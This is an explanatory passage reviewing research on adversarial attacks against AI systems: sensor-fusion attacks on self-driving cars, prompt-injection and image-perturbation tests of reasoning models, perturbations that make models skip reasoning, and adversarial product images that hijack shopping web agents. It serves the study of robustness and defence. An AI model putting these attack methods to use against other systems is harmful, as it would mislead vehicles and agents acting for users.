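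Self-driving cars combine sensors partly in the hope that an attacker cannot fool them all at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes an attack that fools both sensors with one physical object. A single shape can mislead both because the same surface reflects daylight and laser pulses. The researchers optimised the shape so that both sensors would miss the object, which could make a car drive into it. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several types of object and methods of combining the sensors. The researchers also 3D-printed the object and recorded it with a real camera and LiDAR. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), Li and others extended the idea in 2024 to an object that attacks camera, LiDAR and radar together.

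Much cruder attacks can also work. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five systems that combine a camera with radar. They applied eight distortions to the camera images, including blur and the effect of an extra lens, and three to the radar data, always to one sensor at a time and without using gradients or optimising the distortions against the systems. Moderate distortions of the camera image still severely degraded both object detection and distance estimates, while the radar distortions did less damage. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the systems' heavy reliance on the camera's much denser data, and a system that hardly uses its radar cannot fall back on it when the camera image is distorted.

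### Giving a model more time to think

Reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering, are the closest tested equivalent of SOFAI's slow solver. Users can make them reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's o1 models harder to attack, without adversarial training for the tasks.

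Letting a model reason for longer made it more robust to attacks on many text tasks with one clear answer. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer "42". The attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

For images, Zaremba and colleagues tested o1 on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures with perturbations of up to 16/255. Other researchers had optimised these perturbations on several substitute models to fool Google's Bard chatbot. More reasoning helped here too, but only a little. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the attack succeeded 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% with the most. This may not reflect greater robustness, because Zaremba and colleagues counted every wrong label as a successful attack, and more reasoning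 also improved accuracy on clean pictures. The perturbations were also not made for o1, so an attack optimised against it could succeed more often.

Zaremba and colleagues also found cases where more reasoning failed to help or made things worse:

- When the rules were ambiguous, attackers rephrased harmful requests to look innocent and usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned.
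- A prompt that made o1-mini reason less also made it easier to attack.
- Attacks succeeded more often when the model spent far longer than usual on a problem, apparently because it had got stuck in an unproductive loop.

Forty people who tried to break the model by hand needed 11 attempts on average at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three settings in between.

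### Reasoning about a corrupted picture

McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning about images fails when the model's vision is too badly corrupted. They compared versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures using an image encoder, which converts the pictures into numbers for a language model. FARE-LLaVA's encoder had some adversarial training, while Delta2-LLaVA had adversarial training throughout. They also tested two much larger models without adversarial training. Each model labelled the Attack-Bard pictures, first immediately and then after describing the picture step by step. The LLaVA models chose from 30 labels and the larger models from 1,000.

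| Model | Clean, immediate | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, immediate | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves robustness only in models that are already somewhat robust, because only FARE-LLaVA and Delta2-LLaVA improved significantly on attacked pictures (at the 1% level). The evidence for such a sharp division is thin. Over 200 pictures, reasoning corrected a net 13 answers for ordinary LLaVA and 19 for FARE-LLaVA. The perturbations had no net effect on Delta2-LLaVA, which scored 62.0% with and without them, so its gain from reasoning on attacked pictures is much the same as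 its gain on clean ones. A safer reading is that reasoning helps a model that can still recognise what is in the picture, but did not make up for poor vision in these tests. On attacked pictures, ordinary LLaVA with reasoning still did worse than either robust version without it.

Another of their tests resembles SOFAI's division of labour. One model described an attacked picture in words, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a label from the description alone. For an attacked picture of an American coot, a black water bird, ordinary LLaVA described an abstract image of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" after both brief and longer reasoning. Delta2-LLaVA described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude chose the wrong bird after brief reasoning but the right one after longer reasoning. Across the dataset, more reasoning did not improve robustness when the descriptions came from ordinary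 LLaVA.

McDonald and colleagues also ran white-box PGD with a very large budget of 64/255, in which the attacker tried to make the model misreport an object's shape, colour or texture. They added a sentence describing the object correctly, told the model to trust the text over the picture, and repeated the sentence up to five times. The attack then needed 63 steps on average to succeed against Delta2-LLaVA instead of 25, while it needed about seven against ordinary LLaVA in either case. They treat the repetition as a simple form of extra computation, but it does not test reasoning, since the prompt contains the answer. The additional steps would also require very little computation from an attacker.

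The most relevant test used InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length. Reasoning for thousands of tokens significantly improved accuracy on attacked images only after the image encoder had been adversarially trained. More robust models did not always gain more from reasoning, since training with a smaller perturbation budget gave higher initial accuracy on attacked images, but some of these models improved little with further reasoning.

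*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that robustness depends on the image encoder. A perturbation of 4/255 reduced a model's score for describing pictures from 121.3 to 12.9 with an ordinary encoder, but only from 108.4 to 95.5 with the most robust encoder tested. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that long reasoning can make a model rely more on its own text and less on the image. If so, a model that initially misreads a picture may become less likely to correct itself as it continues.

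### Attacks on the reasoning itself

An attacker can also target the reasoning directly. In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) found that step-by-step reasoning made three models only modestly more robust to existing image attacks. They then optimised perturbations to make the models skip the reasoning and answer at once, which worked much better than the earlier attacks. SOFAI's design suggests the same weakness, since an attacker could succeed by keeping the slow process from running.

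Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that longer reasoning can also protect smaller open models against text-based attacks. But when an attacker could access the intermediate reasoning steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

The closest thing to an attack on a complete cognitive architecture is the test of web agents in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024). These agents browse shopping sites and forums for a user. One component describes images, another chooses actions, and some agents add a slower process. In one design, an evaluator judges each attempt and writes advice for the next. In another, the agent searches through possible actions and scores the results. The attacker plays a seller who can change only their own product picture, by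 up to 16/256 per colour value, and tries to make the agent pursue the seller's goal, such as adding that product to the basket.

The attacks succeeded in up to 67% of 200 tasks, although the picture took up less than 5% of the page. The researchers traced how an attack spreads by measuring how much harm each component's output could cause. If 80% of the image descriptions promote the attacker's goal and the next component follows half of those, 40% of the resulting actions serve the attacker. An additional component can lower that share by rejecting bad actions, but if it also processes the attacked picture, it can be misled too.

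The evaluator reduced the attack success rate by 23% in relative terms when the attacker did not target it. When the attacker also targeted the slower process, attacks on agents with an evaluator or a search succeeded 15% to 20% more often, in relative terms, than attacks on agents without one. Instructing the agents to be careful and checking their components for consistency brought only limited improvement.
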